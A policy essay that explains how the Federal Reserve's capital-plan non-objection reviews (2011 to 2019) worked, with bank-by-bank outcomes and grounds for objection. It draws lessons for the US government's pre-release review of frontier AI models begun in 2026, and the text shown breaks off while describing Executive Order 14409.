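# What bank supervisory non-objection regimes teach about external sign-off on frontier AI model releases

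## What a supervisory non-objection is, and why it is compared with AI release review

A supervisory non-objection is a regulator's statement that it will not oppose a step a bank proposes to take. The bank must have this statement before it acts. The best-known example began in 2011, when the Federal Reserve started requiring the largest US banks to submit yearly plans for dividends and share buybacks. If the Federal Reserve objected to a plan, the bank could make only the payments that the Federal Reserve approved, according to Liberty Street Economics, a New York Fed blog.

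AI developers now face a similar wait. Since June 2026, the US government has in effect been reviewing some of the most capable AI models before their developers release them. People who want to establish this practice more firmly, or to end it, have looked to banking for a precedent.

### Supervisors and capital

In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026), Daniel Tarullo, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, describes bank supervision as active oversight of a bank's safety and soundness. This goes beyond enforcing rules and extends to practices that no statute or regulation addresses. He points out that most of what supervisors tell banks is not legally binding, but banks usually comply anyway.

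Three federal agencies supervise banks in the United States. The Federal Reserve oversees the holding companies that own banks, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. In the euro area, the European Central Bank directly supervises the largest banks. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, supervises banks.

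Much of bank supervision concerns capital. Suppose a bank owns $100 of loans, bonds and cash, and owes $92 to depositors and other lenders. The remaining $8, which belongs to its shareholders, is its capital. If $5 of loans go bad, the shareholders lose $5 and the depositors lose nothing. If $10 go bad, the bank can no longer repay everyone.

Regulators usually compare a bank's capital with its risk-weighted assets rather than its total assets. Each asset is weighted by its estimated risk, so cash counts for nothing and an ordinary business loan counts for roughly its full value. The common equity tier 1 (CET1) ratio is a bank's highest-quality capital, mostly common shares and retained profits, divided by its risk-weighted assets. If the $100 of assets in the example come to $80 after weighting, the ratio is 8 ÷ 80, or 10 per cent.

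If the bank now pays its shareholders $2 in cash, its capital falls to $6, its weighted assets stay at $80, and the ratio drops to 7.5 per cent. A dividend and a share buyback have the same effect here. The bank has less capital to absorb losses, and its remaining assets are riskier on average because cash was its safest asset.

### What banks paid out on the way into the crisis

That arithmetic matters most just before a crisis, when banks still have the money to keep. Hirtle (2014), in *Bank Holding Company Dividends and Repurchases during the Financial Crisis*, found that the dividends of large US bank holding companies averaged more than $10 billion a quarter in 2005 and 2006 and did not fall below that level until the end of 2008, more than a year after the crisis began. Some firms raised their dividends, including Lehman Brothers, which according to Acharya, Gujral and colleagues (2020),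 in *Dividends and Bank Capital in the Financial Crisis of 2007-2009*, increased its quarterly dividend from $95 million to $118 million in the quarter in which it lost $7 billion, right before it went bankrupt. Citigroup paid out $16 billion between the third quarter of 2007 and the end of 2009, while taking $45 billion from the government. Acharya and colleagues also quote an estimate by Eric Rosengren of the Boston Fed that the largest banks would have kept nearly $80 billion, close to half of the public money they needed in the autumn of 2008, if they had stopped paying dividends when interbank lending rates first showed strain.

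Acharya and colleagues explain the continued dividends as a transfer to shareholders from creditors, or from the taxpayers who rescue them, who cannot recover money a failing bank has paid out. Because accounts are slow to show losses, a distressed bank can look healthy while it pays. Hirtle doubts that this was the main motive, because buybacks would have moved money to shareholders just as well, yet they had fallen by about half by late 2007 and almost to nothing by mid-2008. This pattern fits better with banks fearing what a dividend cut would signal. Investors read a cut as bad news about future profits, and in a panic a bank that cuts alone may frighten the lenders it depends on.

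On either account, the bank's own board was badly placed to decide by itself. If the motive was transfer, its interests differed from the public's. If it was fear, even a prudent board would have found it too risky to cut payouts first, and an outside decision covering all the large banks at once would have helped it. The Federal Reserve later described its yearly review as, among other things, a counterweight to the pressure to signal strength through payouts. Acharya, Le and Shin give a further reason. In their model, banks' payouts affect one another's risk of default, and when those effects are strong, banks that set dividends separately can pay out more than is good even for the banks as a group.

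### From the 2009 stress test to the capital plan rule

At the end of 2008, all 19 of the largest US bank holding companies met the minimum capital standards, but few people found this reassuring. In February 2009, supervisors began testing all 19 at once under the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program (SCAP). The Federal Reserve (2009) explained in *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* that supervisors were now assessing whether a bank would still have enough capital at the end of 2010 if the economy did worse than forecasters expected, rather than whether it had enough already.

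Each firm estimated its own losses and revenues over two years under two economic scenarios. Supervisors reviewed the estimates, compared them with independent benchmarks and arrived at their own figures. In the harsher scenario, the 19 firms would lose $600 billion, with a loss rate on loans of 9.1 per cent, higher than in the worst years of the 1930s. A firm passed if it would finish 2010 with Tier 1 capital above 6 per cent of risk-weighted assets and common equity alone above 4 per cent. Tier 1 capital is common equity plus some preferred shares and similar instruments. Ten firms fell short, by $185 billion in total. Since the end of 2008, asset sales, conversions of other capital into common equity and better earnings had already reduced the gap to $75 billion.

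Those ten banks had a month to write a plan for filling the gap, which their supervisors had to approve, and until early November to carry it out. The Federal Reserve (2009) reported that they had added more than $77 billion of common equity by then. Supervisors usually keep examinations confidential, but they published these results bank by bank because they thought openness would do more to restore confidence.

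SCAP was a single emergency exercise focused on raising capital. The capital plan rule of November 2011 made the forward-looking test annual and applied it to the capital that firms planned to pay out. The Federal Reserve's *Capital Plans* (2011) justifies the rule on the grounds that many firms had made large payouts before the crisis "without due consideration" of what a long downturn would do to them. The rule covered about 34 holding companies, each with at least $50 billion in assets. Each had to submit a plan by 5 January, looking at least nine quarters ahead, and the Federal Reserve had to object or give notice of non-objection by 31 March. It did this through the Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review (CCAR).

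### The forms a decision can take

Non-objection is one of the ways bank regulators control what a bank does next. These ways differ in who has to make the case and in what happens if the regulator does nothing.

| Form | Banking example | Who has to make the case | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | A payout larger than the bank's capital plan provided for | The bank | No permission |
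| Non-objection | The yearly capital plan | The bank | No permission |
| Notice, then a waiting period | Buying control of a bank | The regulator, before time runs out | Permission |
| Notice only | Certain acquisitions of control, reported after the event | Nobody at that stage | Nothing: the deal is done |
| Correction afterwards | An order to stop an unsafe practice | The regulator | The practice goes on |

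Prior approval is the most demanding form. Under the 2011 rule, a bank that wanted to pay out more than its plan set out generally had to apply, stating the purpose and terms of the payment. The Federal Reserve committed to act within 30 days of receiving a complete application, but it could refuse solely because information was missing. Congress has required approval for many other steps, from mergers to opening branches, and Tarullo counts these requirements as an indirect source of supervisory power. A bank has reason to listen to supervisors' informal advice if it will need their approval later.

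With a non-objection the burden is on the bank too, although the term suggests otherwise. One ground for objecting to a capital plan was that the bank "has not demonstrated an ability to maintain capital" above the minimums under stress. The Federal Reserve could therefore object if it had doubts, without proving that the bank would fall short. It had to give its reasons in writing, and the bank then had ten days to ask for reconsideration or a hearing. The rule set the Federal Reserve a deadline but did not treat a missed deadline as consent, so a bank still needed a notice of non-objection.

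In practice, withholding a non-objection stops a bank as firmly as refusing an approval, and the Federal Reserve applied the same standards to both. But under non-objection, the decision remains the bank's. Its directors draw up and approve the capital plan, and the Federal Reserve insisted that they and senior management kept the primary responsibility for it. Not objecting to a plan does not mean the supervisor vouches for it, although the public may not see the distinction if the plan goes wrong.

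Under the change-of-control rules, by contrast, a deal can go ahead if the regulator does nothing, even if only because it is overworked. The eCFR's *Transactions requiring prior notice* requires anyone who wants to acquire control of a bank holding company, or of a state-chartered bank that belongs to the Federal Reserve System, to give the Federal Reserve 60 days' written notice. According to Federal Reserve guidance, the buyer may complete the deal from the 61st day unless the regulator has disapproved it or extended the period. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Change in Bank Control*, an agency that decides to disapprove must tell the buyer in writing within three days, and the buyer can ask for a hearing.

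A requirement only to notify the regulator is lighter still. For certain acquisitions of control of a national bank, the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) waives the advance notice and requires only a filing within 90 days after the transaction. If the regulator disapproves of the completed transaction, it must use some other power.

Supervisors' tools for correcting a bank after it has acted have historically been either too strong or too weak. In its early decades, the OCC could close a national bank that broke the statute, but this was so drastic that it often chose not to. It had no legal means to act against a bank that was imprudent but compliant. Tarullo traces how Congress filled this gap, beginning in 1966 with the power to issue cease-and-desist orders against "unsafe or unsound" practices. Such an order works well against an ongoing practice, but it comes too late for a dividend,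 because shareholders already have the money.

One regime can combine several of these forms. Under the 2011 rule, a well-capitalised bank whose results matched its projections could exceed its planned payouts by up to 1 per cent of its Tier 1 capital if it gave 15 days' notice and the Federal Reserve did not object. A bank that did not meet these conditions, or that wanted a larger increase, had to submit an application.

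### What a release review would examine

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early and influential proposal, limited the term to highly capable models that could have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. The US government now uses a narrower definition. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), defines a "covered frontier model" as one that passes a threshold of cyber capability on a classified benchmark. The order sets up a voluntary framework and disclaims any mandatory licensing.

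A release makes a model available to people outside its developer. The developer may give access to a few selected partners, sell it to the public as a service, or publish the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download. The developer can withdraw a service but cannot recall weights that people have copied.

Judging whether a release is safe takes evidence about the model's capabilities and its safeguards. Capability evaluations test what the model can do, including dangerous tasks such as breaking into a computer network. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, theft or misbehaviour, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or securing its weights. A bank stress test similarly considers both the losses a bank might suffer and the capital it has to absorb them. Losses and capital are both measured in dollars, so a supervisor can subtract the losses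 from the capital and compare the result with a minimum, but there is no common unit for a model's hacking skill and the strength of its safeguards.

Bank regulators have a milder version of the same problem. They want to limit the risk of failure, but, as Tarullo notes, nobody can measure that risk directly, so they regulate proxies such as capital. They have, however, had a long time to debate those proxies.

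The case for borrowing from banking anyway is largely that supervision suits industries in which firms understand the technology better than the government does. Wills makes this argument in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, reasoning that supervision combines access to inside information with discretion to act on it. Bank supervisors can examine a new product before it reaches the market, and supervisors of AI developers could likewise delay a deployment or require changes. Wills would start with gathering information and reserve delays for serious risks rather than make every release wait. Wills also concedes that supervisors may decide arbitrarily, defer to an industry that can pay them far more, hold up useful products, and become a target for hackers because of what they know.

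*Frontier AI Regulation* identifies three difficulties that support making decisions before a model's release as well as afterwards: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, nobody can reliably prevent the misuse of a deployed model, and capabilities spread. Each makes problems harder to correct after release, much as a cease-and-desist order comes too late to stop a dividend already paid. Developers in a race may also find, as banks did in 2008, that the first firm to act cautiously is at a disadvantage.

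The comparison is weaker when it comes to delay. If a bank holds back a dividend, the money makes the bank safer and can still go to shareholders a year later. A model held back loses value as competitors catch up, and in the meantime its users go without it, including those who would have used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. An overly cautious regulator therefore does more harm with models than with dividends, but one that wrongly allows a release may be unable to undo the mistake. Should a developer still have to wait for an outside decision before a high-capability release, and if so, on what terms?

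## How the Federal Reserve approved or blocked capital plans

Between 2011 and 2019, the largest US banks waited two or three months each year for the Federal Reserve to decide whether they could carry out their capital plans. The Fed could reject a plan because the bank would have too little capital left after a severe recession, or because its managers did not understand the bank's risks well enough to plan for one. Nearly all rejections were for the second reason. It is also the more useful one for anyone designing a review of AI models, because no single ratio can determine whether a model should pass.

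### One cycle, from October 2014 to September 2015

The 2015 round began on 23 October 2014, when the Federal Reserve published baseline, adverse and severely adverse economic scenarios. In its harshest scenario for the 2012 test, the Federal Reserve (2012) had assumed that unemployment would peak at 13 per cent, share prices would fall by half and house prices would fall by 21 per cent. Of the banks with large trading businesses, six also had to include a sudden shock to world markets in 2015, and eight had to include the default of a trading counterparty, according to the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2015* (2015).

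Plans were due on 5 January 2015. The Federal Reserve's *Requirements in CCAR 2019* (2019) lists what the rule required in each plan: the bank's expected sources and uses of capital, a description of how it assessed its capital needs, its written capital policy, and any significant change it expected in its business. Each bank also had to run its own stress tests, using the Federal Reserve's scenarios and at least one recession scenario of its own design, meant to test that bank's particular weaknesses.

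The Federal Reserve then projected each bank's losses and revenues itself, using the banks' data and its own models. The banks knew only in part how these models worked. The Federal Reserve assumed that each bank would pay every planned dividend and buy back every planned share throughout the recession. It wanted to know whether a bank could survive if it kept paying, as many banks had in 2008, even though a real bank might well stop.

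On 5 March 2015 the Federal Reserve published a first set of stress test results, required by the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. For these, it assumed that each bank would keep ordinary dividends at the previous year's level and stop buybacks, regardless of the bank's own payout plan. A bank planning large buybacks could therefore appear to have enough capital in these results but fall below the required minimums once supervisors included its actual plan.

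The Federal Reserve privately told each bank its result on that second calculation before announcing anything. The bank could then revise its plan once, and only by reducing the payouts. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley all reduced their planned payouts that year and passed.

The Federal Reserve (2015) announced its decisions on 11 March, nine weeks after the plans came in. It did not object to 28 of the 31 plans, and it objected to two, from the US units of Deutsche Bank and Santander. Bank of America received a conditional non-objection, which let it make its planned payouts but required it to fix weaknesses in its planning and submit a new plan by the end of September. It did so, and the Federal Reserve did not object to the new plan. The Federal Reserve had its own models but relied on the banks for the input data, and four banks had supplied wrong data for the results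 published the week before. The announcement corrected their ratios, which turned out to be higher than first published.

The Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2014* (2014) explains that when the Federal Reserve objected to a bank's capital plan, it had typically let existing payouts continue but refused any increase over the previous year, because payouts in those years were modest. The Federal Reserve kept the power to stop payouts altogether. An AI developer in the same position would keep selling its current model while the new one was held back.

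The procedure changed over the years. In 2012 a bank could scale back its plan only after receiving an objection; the private preview began in 2013. In 2012 banks had to resubmit a rejected plan within 30 days, but by 2016 they could choose whether to resubmit, once they had made substantial progress on the problems. From 2016 the Federal Reserve also received plans in April and decided in late June. In 2019 it received plans on 5 April, published stress test results on 21 June and announced its decisions on 27 June, so banks waited about twelve weeks rather than nine.

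### The quantitative test

The test's central calculation is simple once someone has estimated the losses. Suppose a hypothetical bank has a CET1 ratio of 10.5 per cent. The Federal Reserve projects that the recession would reduce the ratio by 5.0 percentage points, and the bank's planned payouts would reduce it by another 1.5. That would leave 4.0 per cent, below the 4.5 per cent minimum.

| | Original plan | Reduced plan |
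|---|---|---|
| CET1 ratio at the start | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Lost under stress | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| Planned payouts | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| CET1 ratio at its lowest | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Result against the 4.5 minimum | Below | Above |

If the bank's risk-weighted assets stay at $200 billion, it starts with $21 billion of capital and loses $10 billion. Paying out $3 billion would leave it with $8 billion, which is less than the $9 billion it needs. If it cuts the payouts to $1.8 billion, it keeps $9.2 billion and passes. The Federal Reserve made this calculation for each of the nine quarters in the planning period and used the lowest result.

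A very similar thing happened to M&T, a regional bank, in 2018. Its capital ratio started at 11.0 per cent. In the stress test, the ratio would have fallen to 4.0 per cent with the bank's original payouts, but it fell only to 4.9 per cent after the bank reduced them, according to the Federal Reserve's *Quantitative Assessment Framework and Summary of Results* (2018). M&T was not penalised for first asking to pay out too much.

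CET1 was one of several capital ratios, and a bank had to meet the minimum for each. In 2016, M&T's original plan left it with a CET1 ratio of 4.6 per cent, the figure at which the invented bank passes. But its broader Tier 1 ratio fell to 5.3 per cent against a minimum of 6, and its total capital ratio fell to 7.5 per cent against a minimum of 8. M&T therefore had to cut its planned payouts, according to the Federal Reserve's *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2016* (2016). The common equity requirement was slightly different through 2015, when banks had to stay above 5 per cent on an older measure called tier 1 common.

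Because of the preview, the Federal Reserve rarely rejected a plan for insufficient capital. In 2013, 2014, 2015, 2016 and 2018, it rejected only two plans for that reason, while on at least eleven occasions a bank whose first plan fell short passed after reducing it. Zions, a Utah bank, was rejected in 2014 when its capital ratio fell to 4.4 per cent in the test, below the 5 per cent minimum, and it did not submit a reduced plan. Ally, the former financing arm of General Motors, was rejected in 2013. It did revise its plan, but its ratio still fell to 1.52 per cent, partly because the Federal Reserve assumed that it might have to pay claims connected with its bankrupt mortgage business.

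In 2012, before the preview existed, Citigroup's capital ratio fell to 4.9 per cent with its planned payouts and SunTrust's fell to 4.8 per cent, according to figures carried by ForexLive. Without any capital actions after the first quarter of 2012, the ratios would have been 5.9 and 5.5 per cent. A year later, either bank could have reduced its planned payouts in private, and the published result would have been a pass.

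A bank that fell short did not automatically receive an objection. The rule said the Federal Reserve "may" object, and in 2018 it chose not to in three cases. State Street, a large custody bank, ended at 4.0 per cent CET1, well under the minimum. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each reduced their payouts and still fell below the minimums for two leverage ratios, which compare capital with total assets or exposures without weighting them for risk. The Federal Reserve reasoned that the tax law of December 2017 had lowered all three banks' ratios for reasons unrelated to how they would perform in a recession, and that lower taxes would help them over time. It gave all three conditional non-objections. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley agreed to limit their payouts to the higher of their total over the past four quarters and their yearly average over the past eight quarters. State Street had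 to improve how it managed its exposure to trading counterparties.

The reasoning is defensible, since the tax law did produce one-off losses on paper. But Zions missed its minimum by 0.6 points in 2014 and received an objection, while State Street missed a different minimum by 0.5 points and did not receive one. The Federal Reserve published the pass mark but could still use its judgement in deciding how to treat a failure.

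### The review of planning and controls

The Federal Reserve used a second test because the first treated all banks alike. That test applied the same recession scenario to a credit card lender and a global trading house, and could miss risks specific to either. Each bank had to identify those risks itself, so supervisors examined how it did this and could object to its capital plan even if its capital ratios were excellent.

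The Federal Reserve's *Qualitative Assessment Framework, Process, and Summary of Results* (2018) divides the review into six areas and gives an anonymous example of a past failing in each.

| Area | A failing that supervisors had found |
|---|---|
| Governance | Managers learned shortly before submitting the plan that lending standards had slipped and reserves were too low. They did not properly account for this, and the board approved the plan. |
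| Risk management | The bank kept a list of its main risks but did not use it consistently in its scenarios or loss estimates. |
| Internal controls | Staff added up losses largely by hand, without proper checks, and the plan contained fundamental errors. |
| Capital policy | The policy had no limits supported by forward-looking analysis and did not set out how the bank could raise its capital. |
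| Scenario design | The bank relied too heavily on events from the last crisis, although its business had changed, so its imaginary recession barely hurt it. |
| Projection methods | Models for one of the largest portfolios used very little data and assumptions that nobody had justified. |

Banks that received an objection generally had several of these failings, none of which had been enough by itself. The 2015 account of the review describes three reasons for rejection: a critical deficiency in an important area, significant deficiencies in enough areas to make the bank's whole process unreliable, or significant deficiencies that supervisors had already pointed out and the bank had not done enough to fix. Legally, the Federal Reserve could object if supervisory problems were unresolved, if the bank's assumptions or its methods for checking its own process were unreasonable, or if the plan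 would be unsafe or unlawful.

These grounds are broad, and the review was organised partly to limit how supervisors applied them. Some teams of supervisors each worked on a single bank, while others compared one kind of work, such as estimating loan losses, across many banks. Together they rated each bank in the six areas. A national committee of senior staff then checked that the ratings were supported by evidence, matched what supervisors had told the industry to expect, and were consistent across banks. For the largest firms, a further committee made its own recommendation. The head of supervision took the recommendations to the Board of Governors, which made the final decision.

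The committee grouped banks by their ratings to help it treat similar banks consistently, but a place in the lowest group was not a reason to object. The standard was supposed to be absolute, so in principle every bank could pass in the same year, or none could. After the decision, each bank, whether or not it had passed, received a letter describing its weaknesses and had to reply with a plan for fixing them. Supervisors tracked the fixes through the year and examined banks further between rounds, so much of the evidence for the spring decision came from work they had already done.

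The absolute standard required different things of different banks. In its December 2015 guidance, the Federal Reserve adjusted its expectations to a firm's size, activities and importance to the financial system. It expected the most from the firms it supervised through its Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee, a group that includes the biggest Wall Street banks. Before that, banks had an August 2013 paper on supervisory expectations and the range of current practice. A bank preparing its plan for January 2014 had less than five months to absorb it.

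The review also covered less in 2018, when supervisors concentrated on how banks identified important risks, designed their scenarios and estimated certain losses and revenues. Banks submitted less paperwork and attended fewer meetings. According to the Federal Reserve, the narrower scope gave examiners more time to test important assumptions.

### The record from 2012 to 2019

In *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2012* (2012), the Federal Reserve published the test ratios, but it told each bank its decision individually. The 2012 entry in the table below therefore shows the four banks that missed a minimum rather than those that received an objection. Three of them had common equity ratios below 5 per cent. The fourth was evidently MetLife, an insurer that was still a bank holding company but was already leaving bank supervision. Its common equity ratio was 5.1 per cent, and RTTNews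 reported its complaint that methods designed for banks did not suit an insurance company.

The Federal Reserve published its decisions from 2013 onward. The following record comes from its *Comprehensive Capital Analysis and Review 2013* (2013) and the yearly results after it. "Planning" means the qualitative ground, and "capital" means the quantitative ground.

| Year | Plans | Open to rejection on planning | Objections | Conditional non-objections |
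|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 19 | 19 | No public list. Below a minimum: Ally, Citigroup, MetLife, SunTrust | No public list |
| 2013 | 18 | 18 | Ally (capital and planning), BB&T (planning) | Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase (planning) |
| 2014 | 30 | 30 | Citigroup, HSBC North America, RBS Citizens, Santander (planning), Zions (capital) | None |
| 2015 | 31 | 31 | Deutsche Bank Trust, Santander (planning) | Bank of America (planning) |
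| 2016 | 33 | 33 | Deutsche Bank Trust, Santander (planning) | Morgan Stanley (planning) |
| 2017 | 34 | 13 | None | Capital One (planning) |
| 2018 | 35 | 18 | DB USA (planning) | Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, State Street (capital) |
| 2019 | 18 | 5 | None | Credit Suisse (planning) |

The Federal Reserve objected to 12 of 199 capital plans, or about 6 per cent, over the seven years with public decisions. Ten of the objections concerned planning alone. Eight of the 12 went to the American arms of foreign banks, including six to two groups, Santander and Deutsche Bank.

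Conditional non-objections were nearly as common, with nine. They suited banks with a real but limited problem. In 2016 supervisors found that Morgan Stanley's scenarios did not adequately reflect the firm's particular risks, and that its controls over the scenarios and some of its models were weak. They judged that this did not undermine the firm's test results, so Morgan Stanley could make its payouts, but it had to resubmit its plan by 29 December or expect an objection. Credit Suisse's condition in 2019 was narrower and, according to CRISIL's *The US Federal Reserve 2019 stress test results* (2019), concerned the assumptions the bank used to project trading losses.

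### Citigroup in 2014

Citigroup missed the common equity benchmark in 2012 and passed easily in 2013. In March 2014 the Federal Reserve objected to the bank's capital plan, even though its own estimate put Citigroup's stressed ratio at 6.5 per cent, above the minimum of 5 per cent.

The Federal Reserve objected because Citigroup could not adequately project revenue and losses under stress for important parts of its global business, and because the scenarios the bank designed for its own tests did not cover the full range of its activities. Supervisors had raised some of these problems before and had not seen enough improvement. They acknowledged that the bank had made considerable progress in risk management generally. They said no single deficiency would have been critical enough for an objection, but together the deficiencies made the planning process unreliable by the higher standard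 they applied to the largest banks.

McCarthy and Khan reported in *CCAR results surprise analysts* that the results surprised some observers and that, of the banks that failed on planning, only Citigroup had been through the exercise before. The surprise is understandable, because outsiders could compare a published ratio with 5 per cent but could not see the ratings in the six areas or the history of supervisors' earlier complaints. The Federal Reserve's public explanation of the Citigroup decision was one paragraph long and did not say which businesses the bank had failed to model.

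There is still a good case for the decision. A global bank is exposed to crises that a scenario centred on a US recession may not capture, and it relies mainly on its own forecasts to prepare for them. If those forecasts are unreliable, a ratio of 6.5 per cent is weaker evidence that the bank could withstand such a crisis.

Borak reported in *Fed Rejects Capital Plans of Citi, Four Others* that the bank then had up to 90 days to resubmit, which would have meant a new plan by 26 June 2014. Two days before the deadline, the Federal Reserve announced that Citigroup and the three other banks with planning failures had asked for more time. The Federal Reserve's *Deadline extension for capital plan resubmissions, no increased capital distribution* (2014) moved the date to 5 January 2015, when the next year's plans were already due. In return, the four banks could not increase their payouts until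 they had a non-objection, which meant a year's wait.

Improving risk management on this scale can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal passage about Deutsche Bank and Santander that the Washington Free Beacon (2016) quoted. Citigroup's improvements were enough for it to pass on 11 March 2015 without having to reduce its planned payouts.

### Santander and Deutsche Bank

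Six of the seven banks that received an objection in 2013 or 2014, including Citigroup, passed at the next yearly review. The exception was Santander Holdings USA, the American arm of the Spanish bank.

Santander, HSBC North America and RBS Citizens first took part in the review in 2014, and the Federal Reserve rejected all three capital plans because of weaknesses in the banks' planning. It had warned that newcomers might struggle, and it expected somewhat less of them. None of the three was short of capital, and RBS Citizens Financial Group (2014) pointed out that its stressed ratios were in the top quarter of the 30 banks. HSBC and RBS Citizens had some experience, since both had gone through a lighter, confidential version of the review in 2012. Both fixed the problems within a year.

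In 2015 the Federal Reserve found "widespread and critical deficiencies" across Santander's capital planning, as quoted in MarketWatch's *Bank Of America Will Have To Resubmit Capital Plan To Fed* (2015). Santander Holdings USA (2015) stressed that its capital was securely above the minimums, and it could still pay the dividends on its preferred shares. In 2016 the Federal Reserve objected a third time. It credited the bank with better projections of losses and revenue, but found continuing problems in how it measured and monitored risk, ran its stress tests and oversaw the work. This time Santander acknowledged that its planning, controls and governance all "require further improvement", in a statement carried by Banker & Tradesman's *30 US Bank Holding Companies Pass Fed's Latest Stress Test*.

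The Federal Reserve objected twice to the capital plans of Deutsche Bank Trust Corporation, even though the unit had far more capital than the minimum. In 2015 the unit held less than 5 per cent of the German group's assets, and Deutsche Bank (2015) noted that the unit's CET1 ratio would not fall below 28.6 per cent even in the worst scenario. The Federal Reserve objected that year because of numerous deficiencies in the unit's planning. It objected again in 2016, when the stressed ratio was 30.1 per cent, more than six times the minimum. It described weak risk measurement, stress testing and data systems, and said that the bank had made too little progress.

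At 30 per cent, no plausible dividend could have endangered the unit. The objection must have been meant to make the bank's managers repair systems that supervisors had complained about, and to do so in public. This is a legitimate use of the power, and Tarullo, then the governor responsible for supervision, said in 2015 that the review provided a structured assessment of banks' risk management as well as a check on their payouts. But the sanction therefore had little to do with the fault. Blocking payouts directly protects a thinly capitalised bank, but it only puts pressure on a very well capitalised one, to a degree that depends on how much the owners want the money.

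That may be one reason Citigroup fixed its problems in a year while the other two took longer. Citigroup's stock market investors were waiting for a larger dividend. The American units of Santander and Deutsche Bank belonged to foreign parent companies, which had other sources of income and other troubles. The other two could equally have taken longer because their systems were worse to begin with, but the published decisions do not give enough detail to tell.

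The Federal Reserve did not object to Santander's or Deutsche Bank Trust's plan in 2017, but neither bank had passed the review of planning. Santander was exempt because the Federal Reserve had just excused banks that it classed as large and noncomplex, which generally meant those with less than $250 billion in assets and limited business outside banking. Deutsche Bank Trust faced only the quantitative test because it had become part of a new American holding company, DB USA, whose own plan went through a confidential review that year. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the 2017 results explains both arrangements in its footnotes.

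DB USA entered the public review in 2018 and failed, with a stressed CET1 ratio of 12.2 per cent. The objection cited its data, its forecasts for many important business lines, its control of models and its internal audit, much the same problems as in 2015 and 2016. Price and Henry, in *Deutsche Bank fails Fed stress test while three US lenders stumble*, reported that the Board's vote was unanimous and that the parent's shares fell 1 per cent after hours, when investors were already worried about the group's health. DB USA passed in June 2019, four years after the first objection, and the parent's shares rose by as much as 4.8 per cent, according to Schroeder and Scuffham (2019), in *Deutsche lifted by Fed stress test pass*.

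### Why rejections became rarer

The Federal Reserve rejected seven of 48 capital plans in 2013 and 2014, four of 64 in 2015 and 2016, and one of 87 from 2017 to 2019. It attributed the decline to improvements at the banks. In June 2019 it reported that virtually all of the largest banks were meeting its expectations for capital planning (Federal Reserve, 2019).

Part of the fall, however, came from a drop in the number of banks that could be rejected. All 33 banks could fail on planning in 2016, but only 13 could in 2017. In March 2019 the Federal Reserve gave up the power to object over planning, except for five foreign-owned firms that had recently joined the exercise and still had material deficiencies. Examiners still reviewed 17 banks' planning that year, but a poor result could no longer lead to an objection for 12 of them. Zions, the one bank to fail on capital alone, left the exercise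 in 2018 after Congress raised the size threshold, as Davis Polk's *Federal Reserve releases 2018 CCAR results* (2018) notes.

The comparison is fairer if it includes only plans that could have failed on planning. Of these, six of 48 (12.5 per cent) failed on planning in 2013 and 2014, compared with 6 per cent in 2015 and 2016 and 3 per cent from 2017 to 2019. So rejections became rarer even among banks still exposed to them. But the numbers are tiny, and the banks that left this group were not a random selection. If Santander and Deutsche Bank Trust had faced the full review in 2017 and failed again, the rate for 2017 to 2019 would have been three of 38, or 8 per cent, and there would have been no decline after 2016.

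Stronger capital explains little of the change. Big banks' common equity had risen from 5.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to 12.5 per cent at the end of 2014, and then stayed at about that level, although the group of banks and the measure changed somewhat. Most of the objections had not been about capital, and banks had already fixed most shortfalls after the preview by reducing their planned payouts.

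Better evidence of improvement comes from individual banks. BB&T, Citigroup, HSBC and RBS Citizens all failed on their capital planning and passed the following year, before the Federal Reserve narrowed the review or exempted any banks from it. This is hard to explain unless the banks fixed at least some of what supervisors had criticised. A count of rejections doesn't show whether they became better at managing risk or at satisfying examiners.

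A bank could also pass without fully meeting the Federal Reserve's standards. In 2016 the Federal Reserve reported that many of the largest and most complex banks still fell short of what it expected in identifying risks, questioning their own results and controlling the process. It objected to very few of them, because it had decided to give banks time as long as they made steady progress. The threshold for an objection was therefore some way below the written standard, and supervisors could move it without changing the rule. When objections fell to zero, an outsider could not have told from the published decisions alone how much of the fall came from banks improving and how much from supervisors moving the threshold.

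## How the US government has reviewed AI releases since June 2026

The US government began reviewing AI models without a set schedule or a public rule, whereas the Federal Reserve had both when it reviewed banks' capital plans each year. Between April and July 2026, the government first questioned one developer's list of users, then forced two models off the market and cleared a competitor's launch. Officials finished a framework for future reviews in August but had not published it by mid-October.

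### Who could use Mythos

In April the AI developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general sale. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the company first gave it to 12 US technology and financial firms so that they could repair their systems before hackers had similar tools. After consulting US security agencies, it added about 40 more software companies. It called the programme Project Glasswing.

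The White House objected when Anthropic wanted to add another 70 organisations. It cited national security and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. Officials did approve a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic then told them that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut that company off at the government's request.

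The White House says it first threatened export controls over this episode, according to Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026). A source close to Anthropic says the company acted without such a threat. Either way, officials were approving users of the model before the government had a written procedure for doing so.

### Executive Order 14409

Meanwhile, a White House draft order asked developers to voluntarily submit models of this kind for a 90-day review. The final version, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, cut the period to 30 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

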